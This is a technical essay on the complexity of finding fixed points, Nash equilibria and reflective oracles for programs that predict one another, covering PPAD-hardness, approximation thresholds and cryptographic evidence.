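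In October 2026, *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* gave a new algorithm for many dimensions, in which the exponent of log *n* grows only with the logarithm of *k*. It also proved that no algorithm that can only evaluate the map can succeed with a number of evaluations polynomial in *k* and log *n*. Monotone maps are therefore easier than general ones, but harder than contractions when an algorithm can only evaluate the map, since polynomially many evaluations are enough for contractions. An algorithm that reads the programs' code might still do better, but a fast one would be remarkable because it would also solve several types of games, listed in *The Mystery Deepens* (2026), whose complexity has been open for decades.

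### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and neither player has to predict the other. Each can look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher plays heads with probability *x*. The matcher's average winnings are 2*x* − 1 if the mismatcher plays heads and 1 − 2*x* if the mismatcher plays tails. The smaller of the two is largest at *x* = 1/2, where both are zero, so the matcher can find this strategy without any belief about what the mismatcher will play.

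In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which implies that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game choose strategies that maximise their guaranteed payoffs, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Finding such a strategy is a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Khachiyan showed in 1979 that computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so these equilibria are easy to find, even in games with thousands of moves.

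The shortcut fails for zero-sum games with three players. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is the negative of the other players' total. Adding such a player to a two-player game does not change the original players' equilibria, so finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is PPAD-hard, as it is for general two-player games.

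## How strong is the evidence for hardness, and do rough answers escape it?

A proof that a problem is PPAD-hard rules out a fast algorithm only if PPAD contains problems outside P. Nobody has proved that it does, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for End-of-Line, the search for another end of a path in a network too large to write down. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) added the condition "unless PPAD ⊆ P" to a hardness result about a market for assigning goods such as dormitory rooms. The belief that PPAD is hard rests partly on lower bounds for restricted algorithms and partly on cryptography.

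### Algorithms that can only evaluate the map

Some lower bounds need no unproved assumption because they apply only to algorithms with limited access to the network. Suppose an algorithm can query one node at a time, and each query returns only the nodes that come before and after it. The following argument is a derivation, not a published theorem. An adversary constructs the network as it answers the queries. When the algorithm queries the last known node of the line from the start, the adversary extends the line to an unseen node. When the algorithm queries any other new node, the adversary declares that node isolated. Each query uses up at most one new node, so the algorithm can't find an end of the line until it has queried nearly all 2ⁿ nodes.

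Random guessing helps, but not enough to make the search feasible. If a line of 2^(*n*/2) nodes is hidden in random order among the 2ⁿ nodes, a guess hits the line about once in 2^(*n*/2) tries, and walking along it from the start takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. With *n* = 100, either method needs about 10¹⁵ questions.

Hiding the line inside a continuous map, as in the tube construction, extends such bounds to fixed points, with the number of dimensions replacing *n*. The 1989 bound of Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis covers only deterministic algorithms, but a later one also covers randomized algorithms. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) states the later bound as at least 2^(*cd*) evaluations in *d* dimensions, for some positive constant *c*, even when the permitted error and the factor by which the map may stretch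 distances are both constants.

These bounds do not apply to an algorithm that reads the circuits. If the successor circuit simply adds 1 to a node's name and stops at the last name, an algorithm that reads the circuit can see where the line ends, but one that can only query it has no such shortcut. Similarly, solving satisfiability by testing assignments one at a time can take 2ⁿ tests, but this does not prove that P differs from NP. Complexity theorists often restate bounds of this type as oracle separations, which show that two classes differ when every algorithm may consult a certain black box. Ghentiyala and Li (2025), in *Hierarchies within TFNP*, describe such separations as weak evidence that the classes really differ. The evidence is weaker still for the programs in matching pennies, because they have each other's source code and can do more with it than run it.

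### Networks built from cryptography

Cryptography provides networks with no known shortcut, even for someone who can read the circuits. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen built the first in 2015. Each node on their line consists of a number *i* and a tag that a secret key assigns to *i*. The successor circuit checks the tag and, if it is right, returns *i* + 1 with the next tag. The circuit must contain the key to do this, so they hide the key with indistinguishability obfuscation. This scrambles a program without changing what it computes, and nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. Finding the end of the line means producing the tag of the last number, and the only known way to do that without the key is to follow the line node by node.

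This circuit only computes successors, but End-of-Line also requires a circuit for predecessors. Charles Bennett's bookkeeping method for reversible computing solves this problem. Each node stores earlier points of the walk, chosen so that every step can be undone. The number of stored points grows only logarithmically with the line's length.

Obfuscation was a weak basis for hardness in 2015, because attackers kept breaking the proposed schemes. Later constructions instead use a calculation that takes a very large number of steps, such as repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large secret primes. Nobody knows a shortcut for this without the primes. Each node consists of a step number, the current value and a short proof that the value is correct. The proofs have to be unique, since a second acceptable proof might start another line with an end that is easy to find. They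 are secure if learning with errors is hard, meaning that it is hard to solve linear equations modulo a whole number after small random errors have been added to the right-hand sides. A polynomial-time algorithm for End-of-Line would therefore break at least one of two assumptions, that repeated squaring has no shortcut or that learning with errors is hard.

A large quantum computer could factor the product and so take the shortcut in repeated squaring. Learning with errors is enough by itself under the stronger assumption that it also resists attacks that run in somewhat less than exponential time.

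This is better evidence than the evaluation bounds, because it concerns algorithms that may read everything. But it depends on assumptions stronger than the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert and are the minimum that most cryptography needs. One-way functions may not be enough. Rosen, Segev and Shahaf showed in 2017 that if a construction uses a one-way function, or even a trapdoor function of the kind used in public-key encryption, as a black box (without using its code), the resulting End-of-Line networks must have a nearly exponential number of solutions. The obfuscated line has only one solution, so a black-box proof from these weaker assumptions would need a different kind of network, and nobody has shown that one is impossible.

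They also found that no black-box construction can turn PPAD problems that are hard on average into one-way functions. So finding fixed points could remain hard even if cryptography failed.

### A constant error in many dimensions

A forecaster that needs only rough probabilities avoids hardness results that apply only at high precision. But rough answers can be hard to compute too, as Rubinstein showed in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) and in related work on games with many players. For maps that stretch distances by at most a constant factor, there is a constant δ, independent of the dimension, such that finding a point that the map moves by at most δ is PPAD-hard.

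This result already allows for some bad forecasts among many good ones, because its distance is the root mean square of the changes in the coordinates. With a thousand forecasts and δ = 0.1, ten could be completely wrong, off by 1, if the other 990 were exact.

The simplest way of hiding a line fails under such a tolerance. If the corners of a 100-dimensional cube represent nodes with 100-bit names, two names that differ in one bit are only 0.1 apart, so an error of that size could confuse them. Rubinstein instead represents the nodes by an error-correcting code, a set of longer names in which any two differ in a fixed fraction of their places. If that fraction is a quarter, the distance is 0.5 however long the names are.

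The same hardness appears in games with many players, each of whom has two moves and interacts with only three others. But the constant in the original proof is extremely small. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) argues that it would stay very small even after optimizing every part of the proof, and introduces a simpler problem that gives large constants.

In this problem, also called Pure-Circuit, every node of a circuit holds 0, 1 or a third value that means "undecided". *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) uses a version with three types of gate. A NOT gate reverses a 0 or a 1. An OR gate returns 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. A PURIFY gate has two outputs, at least one of which must be 0 or 1. If its input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it. Where an input is undecided and no rule applies, the output may be anything.

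A ring of three NOT gates behaves like the liar program. No assignment of 0s and 1s is consistent around the ring, so all three nodes must be undecided. Finding a consistent assignment of 0, 1 or undecided to every node in a whole circuit is PPAD-complete, even though the problem involves no probabilities or numerical precision. Much of the difficulty of finding consistent beliefs therefore comes from deciding which answers can be definite.

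Reductions from Pure-Circuit give the exact value of ε at which hardness ends for one class of games. In these games, each player has two moves, and payoffs range from 0 to 1 and depend on a network of neighbours. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2 the problem is trivial, because every player can toss a coin. Each player then gets the average of the two moves' payoffs, which is below the better one by half the difference between them, so by at most 1/2.

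### Two players

Two-player games are easier to solve if a constant error is acceptable. In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that such a game always has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of moves. An algorithm can therefore find one by trying all short lists.

The proof uses random sampling. It starts with an exact equilibrium of a game with *n* moves per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player draws *k* moves at random from their equilibrium strategy, with repeats allowed, and mixes evenly over the moves drawn. Every sampled move is a best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. If replacing that strategy with the opponent's even mix changes the payoff of every move by at most ε/2, each sampled move still has a payoff within ε of the best one.

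The required sample size can be derived from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. The chance that a given move's payoff changes by more than ε/2 is at most 2*e*^(−*k*ε²/2). There are 2*n* moves to check, so a suitable sample exists if 4*n* times *e*^(−*k*ε²/2) is below 1, that is, if

*k* > 2 ln(4*n*)/ε².

For a million moves and ε = 0.1, this gives a list of about 3,040 moves. Doubling the number of moves in the game adds only about 139 to the list. But for a thousand moves, the formula gives 1,659, which is more than the game has, so the theorem doesn't help at that size.

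Checking every pair of lists takes quasi-polynomial time, about *n* to the power of (log *n*)/ε² steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Ignoring ε and the constant, a thousand moves would take about 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ steps. That is far too many in practice, but far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ or so subsets of a thousand moves. The two-player problem at constant error is therefore probably not PPAD-complete, because if it were, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

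Rubinstein showed that there is little room for improvement if we assume the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which is a stronger assumption than that PPAD is not contained in P. The hypothesis is that solving End-of-Line takes time exponential in the length of its two circuits, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. The proof turns a network of size *m* into a two-player game with *N* moves, where *N* is about 2^√*m*. Since *N*^(log *N*) is then about 2^*m*, an algorithm that solved the game in much less than *N*^(log *N*) time would solve End-of-Line faster than the hypothesis allows.

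In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that would refute the original exponential time hypothesis, and so did Anthropic's model Claude. That hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three variables in each clause. The results do not directly contradict the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported algorithms reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors, which the PPAD hypothesis already allows.

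Polynomial-time algorithms exist if the error may be large. For two players, the best guarantee that Deng and colleagues cite is an error of about 0.3095, down from 0.3393 in 2008. For three players it is about 1/2, and the known guarantees approach 1 as the number of players grows. An error of 1 guarantees nothing, since no player can gain more than that by switching strategies. Deng and colleagues prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, this worsening is unavoidable, because for every constant ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of ε.

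The proof builds a larger game from a hard two-player one. Each player of the larger game submits a sequence of *t* entries, and each entry names one move for each player of the original game. In each of *t* rounds, a filter reduces the weight of the sequences whose current entry does worst against the players' average play, until the total weight is a fraction *q* of what it was. A player earns 1 if the filter never reduces the weight of their sequence and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most *q*^*t*. If the players' average play never comes close to an equilibrium of the original game, some sequence would almost surely avoid any reduction, and any player could gain almost 1 by switching to it. So if most players cannot gain that much by switching, their strategies must contain an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

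### When some of the answers may be wrong

A forecaster might also ignore a small share of the programs and aim to be only roughly right about the rest. A similar allowance does not help with ordinary formulas. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of 1992 and later refinements show that satisfying even 90% of the clauses of a satisfiable 3-SAT formula is NP-hard. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that fixed points also remain hard to find when a small share of the conditions can fail.

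The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns generalized circuits, which may contain loops. Each of *d* nodes has a value between 0 and 1 and is the output of one gate. A gate can output a constant, copy a value, multiply it by a constant, add two values (with a cap at 1), subtract one from another (with a floor at 0) or compare them. With a tolerance of τ, an arithmetic gate must be right to within τ. A comparison gate must output at least 1 − τ if the first input is smaller than the second by more than τ, and at most τ if it is larger by more than τ. If the inputs are within τ of each other, any output is allowed. As Anagnostides and colleagues state it, the conjecture is that for some constants τ, between 0 and 1/4, and γ, between 0 and 1, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy at least (1 − γ)*d* of the gates with tolerance τ in a generalized circuit where each node feeds at most two gate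 inputs.

The conjecture is a stronger claim than Rubinstein's result for maps, which already allowed some bad coordinates. A coordinate of such a map may depend on a long computation over many others, but each gate in a generalized circuit reads at most two nodes, so letting one gate fail may break a long chain of dependence.

OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in a preprint dated 25 September 2026. Anagnostides and colleagues decline to treat the conjecture as an established theorem until human experts have verified the proof. Panageas and colleagues note that the proof covers the original, stronger form, which requires a quasilinear reduction, one that enlarges a problem only by logarithmic factors. The size increase affects how strong a lower bound on running time the reduction can give. If a problem of size *m* takes about 2^*m* steps and the reduction squares its size, the reduction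 shows only that a new problem of size *s* takes at least about 2^√*s* steps. A quasilinear reduction preserves nearly all of the exponent. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, combines the conjecture with the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD to get these more precise lower bounds. If OpenAI's proof is correct, the bounds require assuming only the hypothesis.

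A correct proof of the conjecture would also remove an assumption from several results about markets and games. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) showed that if the conjecture holds, it is PPAD-hard to find market prices at which every buyer gets a bundle within some constant fraction of the best they can afford. Panageas and colleagues had a similar result for constant errors in their market for indivisible goods. Papers from October 2026 still assume the conjecture in such theorems. The conjecture also implies that finding roughly right answers for nearly all the programs in a group can be as hard as any problem in PPAD, even if each program depends on only one or two others. A proof would not settle whether PPAD is contained in P.

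The problem is hard only if the share of gates that may fail is small. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit thresholds above which some versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm removes enough nodes that the remaining loops lie in small separate groups, then handles each group on its own. The removed nodes account for the gates that fail. A forecaster who may ignore enough programs can break up circles of mutual prediction in the same way.

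### Are typical instances easier?

All these results concern the worst case, which can be misleading. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponentially many steps on specially built examples but is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained the difference with smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to the input and measures the average running time. That noise is enough to destroy the structure that makes simplex slow on the bad examples.

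Small random changes to the payoffs do not make Nash equilibria easy to find. Suppose an algorithm could find exact equilibria of two-player games after every payoff is randomly changed by up to σ, in average time polynomial in *n* and 1/σ. An equilibrium of the changed game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, because each payoff differs by at most σ, so no player can gain more than 2σ by deviating. Setting σ to half the tolerance *n*⁻ᶜ at which Chen, Deng and Teng proved PPAD-hardness would then give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

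This argument does not extend to noise of constant size, because it would then yield only a constant approximation, which Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm already finds in quasi-polynomial time. In 2020, Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein used a different argument to prove that computing an exact equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-hard, under randomized reductions, even with noise of constant size.

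Completely random games are usually easy to solve. If each player has *n* moves and every payoff is an independent random number, a given pair of moves is a mutual best reply with probability 1/*n*². There are *n*² pairs, so on average there is one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and for large *n* the probability of at least one is about 63%. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed in 2007 that a large random game almost always has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two moves, and a simple search finds it in polynomial time.

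The cryptographic constructions give the opposite result for a different distribution. They generate hard networks at random, and under their assumptions no efficient algorithm solves more than a negligible share of them. Average difficulty therefore depends on how the instances are generated. Programs that predict one another are neither random tables nor networks designed to hide a secret, so neither result shows how hard it is to find consistent forecasts for a typical group of them.

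## How hard is a reflective oracle for a finite set of programs?

Programs that predict one another through a reflective oracle pose a fixed-point problem with one unknown probability for each question they can ask the oracle. For a finite list of programs, solving it amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium in a many-player game, so hardness results about games apply.

### The definition

Fallenstein and colleagues work with programs that can toss coins of any rational bias and call an oracle *O*. A query is a pair (*M*, *p*), where *M* is a program of this kind that finishes with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, and *p* is a rational threshold between 0 and 1. A call is one use of the oracle on a query, so a program can make several calls on the same query. Let P(*M*) be the probability that *M* returns 1 when it runs with *O*. The oracle is reflective on a set *R* of queries if two conditions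 hold for every (*M*, *p*) in *R*:

- if P(*M*) > *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 with certainty;
- if P(*M*) < *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 with certainty.

If P(*M*) equals *p*, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Its answers to different calls are independent, even on the same query. The probability of answering 1 on each query therefore describes the oracle completely, and an oracle for *n* queries is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube.

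Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any oracle and any set *R* of queries, some other oracle is reflective on *R* and agrees with the original on every query outside *R*. We can therefore study a finite list of queries while keeping the oracle's answers to all other queries fixed.

Later work also covers programs that may run forever. In the version Kusum uses, each program has a number *q*, which the oracle compares with the threshold. *q* is at least the program's probability of returning 1 and at most 1 minus its probability of returning 0. For a program that returns 1 half the time, returns 0 a fifth of the time and otherwise never stops, *q* can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. All the programs on the finite lists below finish, so *q* equals P(*M*).

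### An agent that makes one call

Suppose an agent must choose action 0 or action 1, and a world program computes what happens after each. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. It cannot estimate an action's average utility by running the world program many times, because other agents in the world may do the same, leading to the same endless regress as in matching pennies.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the regress with a comparison program *E*. It runs the world once with action 1 and once with action 0, which gives utilities *u*₁ and *u*₀, and then returns 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2. If *U*₁ and *U*₀ are the average utilities of the two actions, then

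P(*E*) = 1/2 + (*U*₁ − *U*₀)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. To decide, the agent only calls the oracle on (*E*, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns. It always finishes because it makes only one call, so other programs can safely run it. The agent picks a best action if and only if the oracle is reflective on that query.

In one of their examples, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If the utilities are 1 and 0.75, *E* returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more than two actions compares action 0 with action 1, then action 2 with the winner, and so on, using one query per comparison.

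### Agents with an oracle play equilibria

When *n* such agents share a world, agent *i*'s comparison program *E*ᵢ runs the other agents' code to find out what they do, and each of those agents calls the oracle once on its own query. Theorem 4.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues shows that the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the *n* queries (*E*ᵢ, 1/2).

The proof shows that reflectivity and Nash equilibrium place the same condition on each agent. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 on agent *i*'s query, which is also the probability that agent *i* plays action 1. Because calls are independent, *E*ᵢ evaluates both actions against opponents who randomize independently with probabilities *s*ⱼ, as in a game. P(*E*ᵢ) is therefore above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff against those strategies. Reflectivity and Nash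 equilibrium both require *s*ᵢ to be 1 in that case and 0 if action 1 has the lower expected payoff, and both allow any value if the payoffs are equal.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let the matcher play heads with probability *x* and the mismatcher with probability *y*. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the matcher's comparison program returns 1 with probability *y*, and the mismatcher's with probability 1 − *x*. Reflectivity then imposes the same conditions on *x* and *y* as the players' preferences do, so both must be 1/2.

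Every equilibrium of a game also comes from some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers who must each choose a side of the road have three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin. There is a reflective oracle for each. This section discusses how much computation it takes to find any one reflective oracle.

### Equilibria yield oracles

Conversely, Theorem 5.1 turns a list of *n* queries into a game if the programs in those queries call the oracle only on queries from the list, and at most *B* times per run.

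The game has a main player for each query, and the oracle will answer 1 with the same probability that this player plays 1. Playing 0 earns main player *i* the threshold *p*ᵢ. Playing 1 should earn P(*M*ᵢ) on average, so that the player prefers 1 exactly when the oracle should answer 1.

A program that calls the oracle twice on the same query complicates this, because it receives two independent answers while a player makes only one move. Self-reference causes a similar problem, because a player's payoff from an action can't depend on that player's own mixing probabilities. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give each main player *B* copies, which must play 1 independently and with the same probability as the main player. Each copy has an auxiliary player that enforces this matching probability.

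A copy earns 1 if its move matches its auxiliary player's move. The auxiliary player earns 1 if its move matches the main player's but the copy's does not. Fallenstein and colleagues check case by case that this makes the copy and the main player equally likely to play 1, and a short calculation also shows it. Let the main player play 1 with probability *q* and the copy with probability *r*. The auxiliary player expects *r*(1 − *q*) from playing 0 and *q*(1 − *r*) from playing 1, and the difference is *r* − *q*. If *r* were above *q*, the auxiliary player would always play 0, so the copy would too, and *r* would be 0. If *r* were below *q*, both would always play 1, and *r* would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so *r* = *q* in equilibrium.

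The copies' moves can serve as the oracle's answers. Main player *i*'s payoff for playing 1 is the probability that *M*ᵢ returns 1 when its *k*-th call on each query receives the *k*-th copy's move. (Fallenstein and colleagues write this payoff as a polynomial with the same average.) In equilibrium this payoff averages exactly P(*M*ᵢ), so the main players' strategies form an oracle that is reflective on the list.

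The game has *n* main players, *nB* copies and *nB* auxiliary players, for a total of *n*(2*B* + 1). The liar program becomes a game of three players, and a thousand programs that make two calls each become a game of 5,000. A table of payoffs for every combination of 5,000 moves would have more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ rows. But a copy's payoff depends on one other player, an auxiliary player's on two, and a main player's only on the copies that stand in for its program's calls. The game can therefore be written as a graphical game, which has a small table for each player that covers only that player's neighbours. This description is about as long as the list of programs if the list is *explicit*, meaning that each program makes few calls and comes with a table of its return probabilities for each combination of answers.

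### Exact answers can be irrational

Suppose a program asks the oracle twice whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then returns 0 if both answers are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *a*, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − *a*². By the definition of a reflective oracle, *a* must be 1 if 1 − *a*² is above 1/2, but then the program would never return 1. If 1 − *a*² is below 1/2, *a* must be 0, but then the program would always return 1. So 1 − *a*² = 1/2, and *a* = 1/√2, about 0.7071.

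The program returns 1 exactly half the time, but no oracle with rational odds is reflective on this one query. The irrational number appears because the program multiplies two answers. If every program on an explicit list makes at most one call per run, each P(*M*) is a linear function of the oracle's answer probabilities. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) implies that this case is easier. The paper defines a general threshold game, where each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The number must be 0 if a given function of the other players' numbers is positive and 1 if it is negative, and can be anything if it is zero. Taking *p*ᵢ − P(*M*ᵢ) as the function gives the definition of reflectivity on a finite list. The paper proves that if the functions are piecewise linear, an equilibrium with rational numbers exists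 and finding one is in PPAD.

Their functions cannot depend on a player's own number, so a program that calls the oracle about itself needs a copy. The copy and auxiliary players of Theorem 5.1 also follow linear threshold rules. An auxiliary player compares *q* with *r*, and a copy compares its auxiliary player's probability with 1/2. Finding an exact reflective oracle for an explicit list of one-call programs is therefore in PPAD.

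With two calls per run, finding an exact oracle for an explicit list is in FIXP, the class for exact and possibly irrational fixed points, because an arithmetic circuit can compute Nash's map for the game in Theorem 5.1. For programs with more calls, Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound. Three agents with *m* actions each need 3(*m* − 1) comparison queries, and an oracle that is exactly reflective on them contains an exact equilibrium of the agents' game. Finding the oracle is therefore at least as hard as finding an exact three-player equilibrium, which is FIXP-complete. Both bounds are derived from the two theorems.

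### Allowing an error

An oracle is ε-reflective on a list if it answers 1 with certainty when P(*M*) > *p* + ε and 0 with certainty when P(*M*) < *p* − ε. Otherwise, it may answer 1 with any probability. With ε = 0.01, the oracle can use the rational value *a* = 0.7 for the program that forced the answer 1/√2, because the program then returns 1 with probability 0.51, which is within the allowed limits.

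The guarantee for agents follows from the formula for P(*E*). If action 1 is worse than action 0 by more than 2ε, then P(*E*) is below 1/2 − ε and the oracle answers 0 with certainty. The same holds with the actions swapped. An agent with two actions therefore never takes one that is worse than the other by more than 2ε, given what the other agents actually do. If utilities run from $0 to $100 and ε is 0.01, the agent can lose at most $2 by choosing the worse action.

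With *m* actions, each comparison can lower the winner's average utility by up to 2ε, so comparing the actions one after another can lower it by up to 2(*m* − 1)ε in total. A knockout tournament reduces this maximum loss to 2ε times the number of rounds. For ten actions and ε = 0.01, it falls from 0.18 to 0.08.

At least one such oracle is a fixed point of a continuous map. The map replaces the jump at *p* with a ramp of slope 1/(2ε), so the probability of the answer 1 rises linearly from 0 at P(*M*) = *p* − ε to 1 at P(*M*) = *p* + ε. If every answer probability changes by at most δ, the return probability of a program with *B* calls changes by at most *B*δ. The map therefore stretches distances by a factor of at most *B*/(2ε), which is 100 for two calls and ε = 0.01. Finding an approximate fixed point of such a map is in PPAD. Applying the map once to that point gives an oracle with a tolerance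 slightly larger than ε.

The fixed point is easy to approximate when programs call the oracle rarely enough. Suppose each program makes one call on 1% of its runs and none on the rest. By the same calculation, with ε = 0.01, the map halves every distance. It is therefore a contraction, and applying it 20 times shrinks the initial error by a factor of about a million.

### The cost of a tolerant oracle

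When programs depend more heavily on one another, the search remains hard even with a large tolerance. By the argument behind Theorem 4.1, an oracle is ε-reflective on the comparison programs of two-action agents exactly when the agents play a 2ε-well-supported equilibrium, in which every action a player takes with positive probability has an expected payoff within 2ε of the best action's. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a δ-well-supported equilibrium of a graphical game with two actions per player is PPAD-complete for every constant δ below 1. Finding an ε-reflective oracle is therefore PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, every oracle meets the requirement for these queries, because no probability differs from the threshold 1/2 by more than 1/2.

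This hardness holds even for very simple programs. The following derivation adapts the proof to programs that toss no coins, each with a threshold of 1/2. It starts from Pure-Circuit, the PPAD-complete problem in which every node of a circuit holds 0, 1 or "undecided". Each node becomes a program, and we read the node's value from the oracle's answer about that program, as 0 or 1 if the answer is certain and as "undecided" otherwise.

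For a NOT gate, the program makes one call about the input node and returns the opposite of the answer. For an OR gate, it makes a call about each input and returns 1 if either answer is 1. A PURIFY gate has two outputs, at least one of which must be definite. The program for each output makes four calls about the input node. One program returns 1 if any of its four answers is 1, and the other returns 1 only if all four are.

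Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1 about the input. If *x* is at least 1/2, the "any" program returns 1 with probability at least 15/16. If *x* is at most 1/2, the "all" program returns 1 with probability at most 1/16. So for every ε below 7/16, the oracle must give a definite answer about at least one of them. More calls per program bring this limit arbitrarily close to 1/2. If *x* is exactly 0 or 1, both programs return that value. An ε-reflective oracle for these programs therefore solves the circuit.

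The exact limit depends on how many others each agent takes into account. For at most *d* neighbours, Deligkas and colleagues find that the problem is PPAD-complete below δ = 1 − 2/(2^*d* + 1) and solvable in polynomial time at or above that value. For two neighbours, the limit corresponds to an oracle tolerance of ε = 0.3, at which a two-step method works. The first step looks for a query with a definite answer that is acceptable whatever the oracle answers elsewhere, fixes that answer, and repeats until no such query is left. The second step answers every remaining query with a fair coin.

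The coins are acceptable for a remaining comparison program with two undecided neighbours because its average return probability stays within 0.3 of the threshold. The neighbours' answers have four possible combinations. At least one must give the program a return probability below 0.2, since otherwise the answer 1 would have been acceptable throughout. Even if the other three give a return probability of 1, the average is below 3.2/4 = 0.8. By the same argument from the other side, the average is above 0.2.

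Limiting programs to one call does not make the problem easy either. *Pure-Circuit* shows that a kind of threshold game is PPAD-complete for every tolerance below 1/6. In this game, each player must choose 1 if the neighbours' numbers add up to less than 1/2 and 0 if they add up to more. A program can act as a player with two neighbours by picking one of the neighbours' queries at random, making one call on it and returning the opposite. It returns 1 with probability 1 minus half the sum of the two answer probabilities, so a sum of 1/2 in the game corresponds to a query threshold of 3/4. This translation halves the tolerance, so finding an ε-reflective oracle for one-call programs is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/12, and finding an exact one for an explicit list of such programs is PPAD-complete.

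An oracle might also be allowed to give wrong answers about some of the programs. Panageas and colleagues show that, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, a version of the threshold game stays PPAD-hard even when a small fixed share of the players may break the rule. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for Pure-Circuit instances where every node feeds exactly one gate, which works whenever more than one eighth of the gates may fail.

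### Errors in nested queries

Programs often query other programs that make oracle calls themselves. The 2ε guarantee does not weaken as these calls nest more deeply, because the definition compares each answer with what the queried program does when it runs with the same imperfect oracle. The answers may still be completely different from those of an exact oracle.

For example, suppose *M*₀ makes no calls and returns 1 with probability 0.505, and *M*₁ calls the oracle on (*M*₀, 1/2) and returns the answer. *M*₁ always returns 1 with an exact oracle, but with ε = 0.01 the oracle may answer 0 about *M*₀, and then *M*₁ always returns 0. The oracle's later answers about *M*₁ and programs that rely on *M*₁ will be accurate, but they may all be the opposite of an exact oracle's.

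A program can reduce this sensitivity by estimating a probability instead of testing one threshold. Kusum notes that programs with a reflective oracle can compute such probabilities to any precision. One way is bisection, in which the program calls the oracle about *M* with threshold 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. An ε-reflective oracle answers 1 at threshold *p* only if P(*M*) is at least *p* − ε, and 0 only if P(*M*) is at most *p* + ε. After *k* calls, the middle of the remaining interval is within ε + 2^(−*k*−1) of P(*M*). Seven calls with ε = 0.01 give an error of at most 0.014, and further calls can't reduce this bound below 0.01.

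Let η be this bound, and consider a chain of programs in which each estimates the return probability of the one before and tosses a coin with that bias. The errors add up, so after ten links the last program's return probability is within 10η of the first's, or 0.14 for η = 0.014. But if each program doubles the distance of its estimate from 1/2 before tossing the coin, it doubles both the error it inherits and the error of its own estimate. The bound after ten links is then (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024)η = 2,046η, which for η = 0.014 is more than 1 and therefore uninformative. To keep this bound within 0.1, η must be no more than about 0.000049. Each further link of this kind requires one more binary digit of precision.

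### Oracles with a time limit

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes an oracle that only has to be right about programs that finish within a time limit. In the obvious design, a query includes a program and a number *n*, and the oracle must be right if the program finishes in time polynomial in *n*.

That limit fails because a program can give the next program more time than it had. Let *A* be any program that takes no input and makes no oracle calls. A second program receives *n*, simulates *A* for *n* steps and returns the result if *A* has finished. Otherwise, it calls the oracle about itself with 2ⁿ in place of *n* and returns the answer. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about *n* steps, so each run is short. Starting from *n* = 10, the next run simulates 1,024 steps, and the one after that simulates more than 10³⁰⁸. If *A* ever finishes, some run in the chain reaches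 its result, and the oracle must correctly answer every call leading to that run.

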